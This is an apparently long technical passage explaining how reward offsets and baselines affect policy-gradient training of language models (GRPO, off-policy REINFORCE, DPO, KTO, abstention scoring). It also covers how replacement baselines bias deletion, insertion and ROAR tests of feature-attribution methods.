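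An offset leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the same for every option the learner can choose. Adding the same offset to every response to a prompt therefore has no effect on the best policy, even if the offset differs between prompts, because the model chooses only the response. A bonus for long responses can change the best policy, because the model can choose how long its response is. Even an offset that is the same for every option can affect what is learned if the training algorithm does something other than maximise the average reward.

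### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

A policy-gradient method samples a response y and changes the model's parameters in the direction r(y) × ∇log π(y). Here π(y) is the response's probability, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. Averaged over many samples, these steps follow the gradient of the expected reward. Developers usually subtract a policy-gradient baseline b from the reward first, which gives

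average update = E[r(y) × ∇log π(y)] − b × E[∇log π(y)]

The second average is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this proof for REINFORCE, the original 1992 policy-gradient algorithm. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response.

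The baseline does change the variance of the updates. Suppose a model chooses between replies A and B with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the rewards are 101 for A and 100 for B, the update is 50.5 when the model samples A and −50 when it samples B. The average update is 0.25, but estimating it accurately takes a great many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is 0.25 for either reply.

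The average reward is not always the best baseline. If reply A has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 1, and reply B has a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.9. But a baseline of 0.1 removes all the noise, because both replies then give the same update of 0.09.

### Offsets under a KL penalty

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref is a KL penalty, based on the KL divergence. With a weight of β, it leads to the same best policy as in the derivation of the log-sigmoid reward:

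π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses to prompt x. Adding C(x) to every reward for that prompt multiplies both the top and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. For example, take β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely. Rewards of 2 and 1 give final probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do rewards of 7 and 6.

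### Group baselines in GRPO

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to a prompt from the model and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The group mean includes each response's own reward, so it is not independent of the response, as the proof requires. This turns out to be harmless. Let bᵢ be the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that

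Rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful response scores 0.75 if we subtract the mean of all four rewards, and 1 if we subtract the mean of the other three. For every response in a group of four, the first score is 3/4 of the second, so using the group mean only makes the steps smaller.

Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because the divisor varies between prompts. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). The division therefore gives the prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)):

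| Success rate | Weight | Relative update without the division | Relative update with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A prompt the model solves half the time still gets the largest update, but that update is now 1.7 times as large as the one for a prompt with a 10% success rate, down from 2.8 times. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this reweighting as a bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick explain that Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO in large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Both are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the choice between them affects which prompts improve first, or which ones suffer if the model can't solve them all.

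Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, from how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With very large groups, the division raises the share of the training signal that comes from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached a success rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help with another, whereas in a language model it can.

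The evidence from real models is mixed. Ge, Yin and colleagues, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. They prove that it speeds up learning under some assumptions and confirm the effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports short runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same problems. After 80 steps, accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs. Such short runs can't show much about the results of longer training.

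The division can change where training settles when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a diversity bonus under which the model should settle on a stable mix of two answers. For groups of four, the predicted share of one answer is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695.

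As a compromise, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, subtract the group mean but divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the division no longer favours some prompts over others. According to ModelScope's *REINFORCE++* documentation, this standard deviation is calculated from the rewards after the subtraction. The order matters when prompts have different offsets. The four cooking and tax rewards in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 2.55, mostly because of the offset between the prompts, and this falls to 0.5 after the subtraction. Dividing by 2.55 instead would make the steps five times smaller, so the offset would still affect the step size even though it had been subtracted from the rewards.

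### Groups in which every response scores the same

A group-mean baseline also removes any difference between a group where every response fails and one where every response succeeds. In both, subtracting the mean leaves every response with a score of zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens for 44% of Big-Math prompts with groups of eight.

Many developers discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and this also affects the baseline. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, discarding the groups of eight without a success raises the average success rate in the remaining groups to about 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that correct answers to very hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this.

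Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, instead look for differences among the failures. They train software agents, where one failed attempt may find the faulty file while another achieves nothing. The model compares its own failed attempts in pairs, and each attempt gets a small bonus or penalty that can never raise a failure's reward above a success's. For Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random bonuses of the same size did not produce the gain.

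### Samples from an older policy

The proof that a baseline cancels assumes that the current policy π generated the responses. Developers often train off-policy, reusing responses from an older policy μ because generating and checking new ones is slow. The baseline term is then b × Σ μ(y) × ∇log π(y), which is usually not zero. The sum points in the direction that makes π more like μ. Lowering the baseline makes π imitate μ more, and raising it pushes π away from μ's responses, whether they are good or bad.

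Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends for a policy that can take any form. If b is below the average reward under μ, the final probability of a response is proportional to

μ(y) × (r(y) − b) − τ

or zero if this is negative, where τ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If b equals the average reward, only the response with the highest μ(y) × (r(y) − b) survives. Suppose the older policy usually writes a mediocre response with a reward of 0.6, sometimes a bad one with a reward of 0, and rarely an excellent one with a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.46, and the formula gives:

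| Baseline | Mediocre | Bad | Excellent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (older policy) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.46 |
| −1 | 65.8% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 21.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.36 | 90.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0.64 |
| 0.46 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

With the baseline at the average reward, the model permanently loses the excellent response. With a baseline of 0, that response becomes more common and would eventually dominate if the developer repeated the process with new samples. A baseline of −1 also avoids this loss, but progress is slower.

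Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 8B on competition maths problems, updating the policy that generated the samples only every 250 steps. Rewards were 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. All seven runs with the group mean as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. The group mean is a standard baseline in on-policy training, so the collapse shows that a baseline's effect depends heavily on which policy generated the samples.

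*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) found that failures should get more weight. With a baseline of c and the same rewards of 1 and −1, a success has a weight of 1 − c and a failure 1 + c. If half of the samples are successes, a baseline of 0.8 gives them only 10% of the total weight. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest when successes had 10–20% of the weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data.

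The two results are compatible because Le Roux and colleagues also multiply the weight of each failure by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. A failure therefore counts for less as the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Without this correction, training can lower a failure's probability without limit, and most of the model's answers on GSM8K were unusable by the end of training. Arnal and colleagues did not use the correction, so a lower baseline was their only protection against this problem.

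Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, suggest that no fixed weighting of successes and failures is best. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied these weights. Extra weight on failures gave quick early gains that later eroded, while extra weight on successes made the models' answers less varied. They therefore adjust the weights during training.

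A KL penalty offers another way to use old samples. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) − β × log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β × log Z(x)

The right side is the same for every response. With rewards of 2 and 1 in the example above, the left side is 2 − 0.38 = 1.62 for one response and 1 + 0.62 = 1.62 for the other. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses this property. If the algorithm subtracts the penalty from each reward and uses the group mean of the results as its baseline, every response has a weight of zero once the model reaches the best policy, so the model stays there regardless of which policy generated the samples.

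The baseline can no longer be chosen freely in this method, because only one value keeps the model at the best policy. Cao and colleagues prove that a slightly lower value can still be worthwhile when the old samples cover few of the possible responses, because it makes the model imitate those samples more and so stay close to responses whose rewards are known. Their argument works for plain text generation, where each new token extends the text, but it doesn't hold in general for an agent that receives unpredictable replies from users or tools.

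### A constant reward at every step

An agent that plays a game or works through a long task may receive a reward at every step, and its choices then affect how many rewards it collects. Suppose finishing a task takes 10 steps and pays 1, while an agent that neither finishes nor quits runs until a limit of 100 steps. A developer adds a constant to the reward at each step:

| Constant per step | Finish after 10 steps | Stall for 100 steps | Quit after 1 step |
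|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.02 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −0.02 | 0.8 | −2 | −0.02 |
| −0.2 | −1 | −20 | −0.2 |

Stalling earns more than finishing if the constant exceeds 1/90 (about 0.011), and quitting at once earns more than finishing if the constant is below −1/9. Shifting learned rewards to a mean of zero is therefore harmless for single responses to a prompt, but it can change an agent's behaviour if the shift applies at every step. The constant would cancel if all episodes had the same length, or if the agent kept receiving it until step 100 after finishing.

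Offsets that vary from step to step can also cancel, provided they add up to the same total on every route. A developer can assign each state of the task a value Φ, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends, and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, which leaves −Φ(starting state) however long the agent takes. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. (The sum here treats early and late rewards as equally valuable; if later rewards count for less, the formula needs a matching discount.)

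Standard GRPO has its own length effect, which comes from dividing each response's contribution by the response's length rather than from an offset. A wrong answer with a score of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but −0.001 if it has 1,000, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. Dr. GRPO removes this division as well.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability c expects c − k(1 − c) from answering. This is above zero only if

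c > k/(1 + k)

The threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. If k = 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Adding 5 to all three scores changes nothing. Adding 0.5 only to the scores for answers lowers the threshold for k = 1 from 50% to 25%, because "I don't know" doesn't get the bonus. Developers can also set the threshold by changing the score for abstaining, which is adjustable in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). If abstaining scores a, the threshold becomes (k + a)/(1 + k).

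*TruthRL* (2025) compared two scoring schemes in GRPO training. When a wrong answer and an abstention both scored −1, the model almost stopped abstaining. When abstentions scored 0, it kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the first scheme gives both the same reward, so the model can't learn to prefer the abstention.

A threshold describes the best behaviour for a given level of knowledge, but training may not reach it. *KARL* (2026) found that scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1 can drive a model into constant abstention early in training. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average when it answers, so it learns to abstain before it can improve. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, every score equals the group mean of 0 and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action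 Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) treats this as a caveat to a 2025 proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise errors in scoring.

*TIAR* (2026) makes the score for abstaining depend on the question. The score is 1 if all attempts to answer fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The break-even point is still a 50% chance of being right, but the incentives on either side are stronger. On a question that the model always gets wrong, abstaining scores 2 points more, instead of 1 point more, than answering.

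*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B with a binary reward that encourages it to express uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

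The KL penalty helps to explain why such a model keeps answering. Suppose a right answer and an abstention both score 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. Abstaining then always earns the top score, so the reward alone gives no reason to answer. But the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the starting model. If that model was right 60% of the time on a question, wrong 35% and abstained 5%, removing the wrong answers leaves 92% right answers and 8% abstentions. If it was right only 1% of the time and abstained 5%, removing the wrong answers leaves 17% right answers and 83% abstentions.

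### The implicit zero in DPO and the explicit one in KTO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It uses the rearranged formula for the best policy to read a reward off the language model itself:

implicit reward = β × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The implicit reward is 0 when the model is exactly as likely to write a response as the reference policy π_ref is. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, subtracting β × log Z(x) = 1.62 gives implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so the 1.62 cancels. The reference policy still affects the loss through the ratio of the probabilities it gives to the two responses. If it makes the preferred response 9 times as likely as the rejected one, the trained model has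 to exceed that ratio before the difference becomes positive.

DPO's objective depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it doesn't control whether the preferred response becomes more likely. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the preferred response's probability can fall while the objective improves. If it drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected response's probability drops from 10% to 1%, the implicit rewards with β = 1 are −0.69 and −2.30, and their difference grows from 0 to 1.61.

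KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns from single responses that people have marked as good or bad. There is no second response to cancel an offset, so the method needs an explicit reference point z. It scores a good response by σ(implicit reward − z) and a bad one by σ(z − implicit reward), and is trained to increase both scores. The reference point comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to such a point. As with sigmoid shaping, the curve is steepest at the reference point, so responses near it have the most influence.

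The table shows how strongly each method updates on a good and a bad response, with β = 1, z = 0 and equal KTO weights for good and bad responses. The second row adds 4 to both implicit rewards.

| Implicit rewards (good, bad) | DPO, the pair | KTO, good response | KTO, bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38, −0.62 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 4.38, 3.38 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The offset has no effect on DPO's update but nearly eliminates KTO's. Raising z to 4 would restore KTO's update, but in practice KTO estimates z from the model's average drift from the reference policy over a batch, which can't correct for an offset specific to one prompt. KTO also makes only weak updates on responses labeled good whose rewards are far below z. It therefore learns little from such a response if the model has made it very unlikely, which is useful only if the label was a mistake.

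## Why tests of a baseline need a baseline of their own

A developer can check what a reward offset does by training a language model and having people judge its answers. Attributions are harder to check because nobody knows the correct split of a network's output among its features. Researchers usually test an attribution method by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. They have to replace those features with something, so the test has its own reference point and can favour attributions that use the same one.

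### Insertion and deletion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined the two most common tests. The deletion test replaces an image's pixels a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image with none of the original pixels and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

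The replacement can create evidence. If the test restores an oval region on a plain canvas, for example, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. Their own attribution method dims random parts of the image to zero, which is closer to a constant colour than to a blur.

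The deletion and insertion tests also reward different kinds of attribution map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) found that deletion scores improve as a map becomes sharper, while insertion scores improve as it becomes more spread out.

### A linear model with two winners

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (5, 4) and the training averages are (4, 1). The output is 9. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same credits for this model. With a baseline of zero, x₁ gets 5 and x₂ gets 4, so x₁ ranks first. With the averages as the baseline, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 3, so x₂ ranks first. The table shows the output after the deletion test replaces the top-ranked feature, and a lower output is a better result.

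| Attribution | Top-ranked feature | Output if the test inserts zero | Output if the test inserts the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | x₁ | 4 | 8 |
| Average baseline | x₂ | 5 | 6 |

Each attribution scores best when the test uses the same baseline as the attribution. As in the loan-default experiment with Shapley values, replacing a feature of a linear model with its baseline value lowers the output by exactly that feature's contribution. The area under the deletion curve is smallest when the largest drops come first, so no other ranking can score better than the one computed from the test's baseline. The insertion test, where higher outputs are better, leads to the same result. After one feature is restored, the zero-baseline ranking gives an output of 5 and the average-baseline ranking gives 4 if the test uses zeros, compared with 6 and 8 if it uses averages.

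Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for other attribution methods. When the test inserts zeros into a linear model, the best possible scores go to integrated gradients with a zero baseline and to three methods that rank features in the same way. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the average effect depends on the pixel's weight but not on its value, so the relevant ranking comes from the plain gradient. (They conclude that the plain gradient then scores best. But noise with a positive average raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the best order is the gradient's ranking reversed. Subtracting the noise would give the result they state.)

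### Eleven replacements on real networks

Researchers can't work out in advance which attribution method a replacement will favour in a deep network. Picard and colleagues therefore scored more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 using different replacements, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose one that made a preferred method look good. The paper charts these rankings but does not count how often the top method changes.

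The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. To see why, the team measured how far off-distribution each altered image was by computing the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was off-distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from steps where it was not. An attribution method can do well on insertion by first restoring whichever pixels bring the network's representation back to normal. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images more than which pixels it normally uses.

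The insertion ranking was also somewhat less stable on a vision transformer. Another team had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make the ranking consistent. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten replacements, and the ranking still depended on which one they used.

They argue that a good replacement should remove information without pushing the image off-distribution. They measured the remaining information by the overall size of the network's raw class scores. The existing replacements that removed the most information also produced the most abnormal images. Some were not neutral even on their own, because ResNet-50 confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the replacement.

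Realistic replacements can instead restore the feature that the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the deletion test removes the snow and an image generator fills the gap, the generator will probably add more snow. The class score then barely falls, although the attribution correctly identified the snow.

Picard and colleagues instead generate one replacement image for each network. They search for an image that makes every activation in the last hidden layer zero, so only the final layer's built-in constants affect the class scores. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average. This replacement offered a better trade-off than the others. But part of that advantage is circular, because the search and the off-distribution measure both use the network's internal representation.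 The method also still assumes that zero is neutral, now for activations instead of pixels.

### Tests of baselines for photographs and tables

The article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used similar tests to compare baselines for integrated gradients. On 1,000 correctly classified photographs, it replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean colour or a blurred version of the image. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, and it matched the best baselines when the test blurred the pixels. The article leaves for future work whether the uniform baseline would benefit in the same way from a test that used uniform noise.

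Neighbouring pixels reveal much about a missing one, so another test in the article replaced a whole box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. This may be because photographers usually put the object in the middle, which is also where the centre of a random map tends to fall.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues compared six baselines on five tabular datasets, including records of card fraud, spam and reoffending. They used four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, and replaced the top-ranked features with random noise. No baseline was best in every test. On average, constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines did about equally well, while uniform and maximum distance baselines often did little or no better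 than a random control. Uniform noise had done well on photographs, so a baseline that works on one kind of data may fail on another.

Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the real distribution of the data. Their results are compatible with this, but some of the baselines were nearly the same. They standardised the numerical features, so a constant baseline of zero is also the average for those features. They also always replaced features with random noise, so the study can't show whether the ranking of the baselines depends on that choice.

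### Retraining on the altered data

Another approach is to let a network learn that the replacement means nothing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the mean colour.
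3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better ranking.

ResNet-50 normally classifies 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

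Hooker and colleagues also used an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They removed the useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, so the ranking looked good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until they reached the four informative features.

On photographs, integrated gradients with a black baseline appeared to work before retraining, but it did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

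ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR also doesn't test the original network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example of the problem this can cause. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that feature, but when ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the other one. Accuracy barely drops, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

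The shape of the removed area matters too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from bird photographs without using any attributions. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about a network, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

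Blurring an attribution map makes the removed areas more compact, but it can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map itself. Song and colleagues still found that blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's distortions. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

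### Models that can handle missing features

ROAR trains new networks for every attribution method it tests. A developer can instead train one model to handle missing features and then explain that model. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out at random, which greatly reduced missingness bias, the distortion caused by a stand-in for missing features. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did something similar for text by training on inputs with most of the words removed at random.

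This approach requires one extra training run, and the explanations describe the deployed model only if the developer deploys the retrained version, so they don't explain a model already in use. Someone who can see only the outputs of a company's model can't use it. The linear correction by Sridhar and colleagues takes less compute and leaves the original network unchanged, but it requires the model's output scores. It also works best with a separate correction for each fraction of missing features, because the bias depends on that fraction.

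Vision transformers offer a solution that takes less compute, because an analyst can drop patches without retraining. Jain and colleagues showed that dropping patches also makes tests of attributions more informative. They removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and recorded how quickly the prediction changed. For each network, they compared its own LIME explanations with those of a separately trained network of the same design, those of a network of a different design, and random ones. On ResNet-50, where they blacked out the regions, all four sets of explanations changed the prediction at about the same rate. On the transformer, where they dropped the patches, its own explanations changed the prediction fastest, followed by those of the separately trained transformer. The ResNet and random explanations had little effect.

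This result explains the original transformer without changing its weights, but it doesn't help explain a convolutional network. Training on full images also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on partial ones, but retraining the transformer with missing patches hardly changed its responses, so the remaining distortion seems small.

A model with built-in support for missing values can still have missingness bias. XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data that builds many decision trees, accepts blank entries, but Sridhar and colleagues found that leaving entries blank caused more missingness bias than inserting the average on two medical datasets. XGBoost sends blank entries down a default branch of each tree, and if the training data contain few blanks, that branch may be largely arbitrary.

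### Planted ground truth

Researchers can score attributions without replacement values by building a dataset where they know what the model should use. In the altered handwritten digits where a bright corner encodes the answer, a good attribution should highlight that corner. This test is easy to run, but it uses an artificial model and provides no direct evidence about the network that someone wants to explain.

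The baseline can still affect the result. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sets the corner's brightness to 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so the corner is black for a zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline must assign that corner zero attribution, even if the network uses its blackness to recognize the zero. The planted clue also counts as ground truth only if the network uses it, and checking this by removing the corner requires another choice of replacement value.

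### Eight reference distributions in front of analysts

If the automatic scores depend on the replacement, people who use the explanations might be better judges. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces missing features. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the same screen layout.

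The deletion and insertion scores didn't match participants' ratings. A zero baseline had the best average deletion score, though the differences between versions were small compared with the spread of the scores. The paper doesn't specify what replaced deleted features, and zeros would have favoured the zero baseline. Participants found this version the most confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating 43% below average. The best insertion score went to a version that draws replacements only from cases whose model outputs fall within a certain range, and its odds of a "clear" rating were 32% below average. Participants preferred the version that draws each missing feature separately from the data, and its odds of a "clear" rating were 52% above average.

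Clarity and confidence also do not show that an attribution is correct. None of the eight versions made decisions measurably more accurate than showing no explanation, but conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and a baseline of average values raised them by 49%.

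## Whether any choice can be justified

Tests of attributions can't establish which reference point is right, because each test has its own reference point. The justification has to come from an argument. Researchers have proposed several arguments, but none settles the choice without a further decision by the analyst.

### Axioms

The uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients and Shapley values determine how to divide credit once there is a reference point, but they hold for any reference point. One reasonable axiom that could narrow the choice is that a feature's contribution shouldn't depend on its units. A baseline of zero fails because 0°C and 0°F are different temperatures. The average temperature passes because it is the same temperature in both scales, but so do the lowest temperature on record and the temperature on any particular day. The axiom therefore rules out zero but doesn't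 determine which of these other baselines is correct.

### A neutral output

Another proposal is to choose a baseline for which the model's output is neutral. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call an output neutral if a user's decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below it. If the baseline's output is at that threshold, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and the threshold, which is often what a user wants to know.

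The trouble is that many inputs produce the neutral output. Suppose a lender's score is income minus debts, in thousands, and the lender approves applicants who score at least 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 40 scores −10, which is 20 points short. Three baselines on the threshold explain this gap differently:

| Baseline (income, debts) | Credit to income | Credit to debts | Total |
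|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| (40, 30) | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| (60, 50) | −30 | +10 | −20 |

Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many such inputs, and choose among them with a rule they call fairness. The rule sets every feature that raises the score to the same percentile p of its distribution, and every feature that lowers the score to the opposite percentile, 1 − p. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and their debts from 0 to 50, the score at percentile p is 100p − 50(1 − p). This equals 10 at p = 0.4, so the baseline is an income of 40 and a debt of 30.

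Their proof that such a baseline exists uses the same idea. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score moves continuously from its lowest possible value to its highest, so it must pass through the threshold. The proof covers networks with a single layer. For deeper networks, they apply the rule backwards layer by layer, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

The percentile rule treats features evenly, but the idea of a neutral output doesn't require it. The experiments give the rule only moderate support. On artificial data and on records of credit-card defaults, the percentile baseline was the only one for which the model's confidence always fell steadily to zero as baseline values replaced the features. Confidence had to end at zero, because replacing every feature puts the model at the threshold. In ROAR, which retrains a network without the top-ranked features,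 the percentile baseline did best on the credit-card data, but drawing baselines from the training data did best on the artificial data.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) takes the model's average prediction as the neutral output. Its background is a distribution of real inputs whose predictions are close to that average, rather than a single point. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) does the same for integrated gradients. Hentschel argues that the average is the best prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case, so an explanation should show how the details of the case move the prediction away from it.

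Hentschel tests the idea on the function f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features follow independent standard normal distributions. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is only 1. A baseline at the average input therefore explains the wrong gap for anyone who wants to know why an output differs from the average. The table shows the average credit to each feature across many inputs, for four reference points whose output is 2 or averages 2:

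| Reference point | Average credit to x₁ | Average credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 0 | 0 |
| Real inputs with predictions near 2 | 0.62 | −0.56 |
| A single neutral point in the tail of the data | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| The single neutral point (−0.62, −0.62) | −0.62 | 0.62 |

The middle two rows are from Hentschel's simulation, where sampling puts the totals slightly off zero. The other two follow from the formula. The last row matters because the percentile rule also selects that point if it sets both features to the same percentile. The output first falls and then rises with x₁, so the rule selects two points instead of one, and they give the features credits of opposite sign.

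Hentschel states that requiring a neutral output fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. Preferring real inputs with predictions near the average to the whole population depends on a reasonable but additional requirement that each reference input be neutral individually. This construction has the practical advantage of giving the same background every time. In a test on handwritten digits, two random backgrounds of 100 images agreed on only about 92% of the ten most important pixels.

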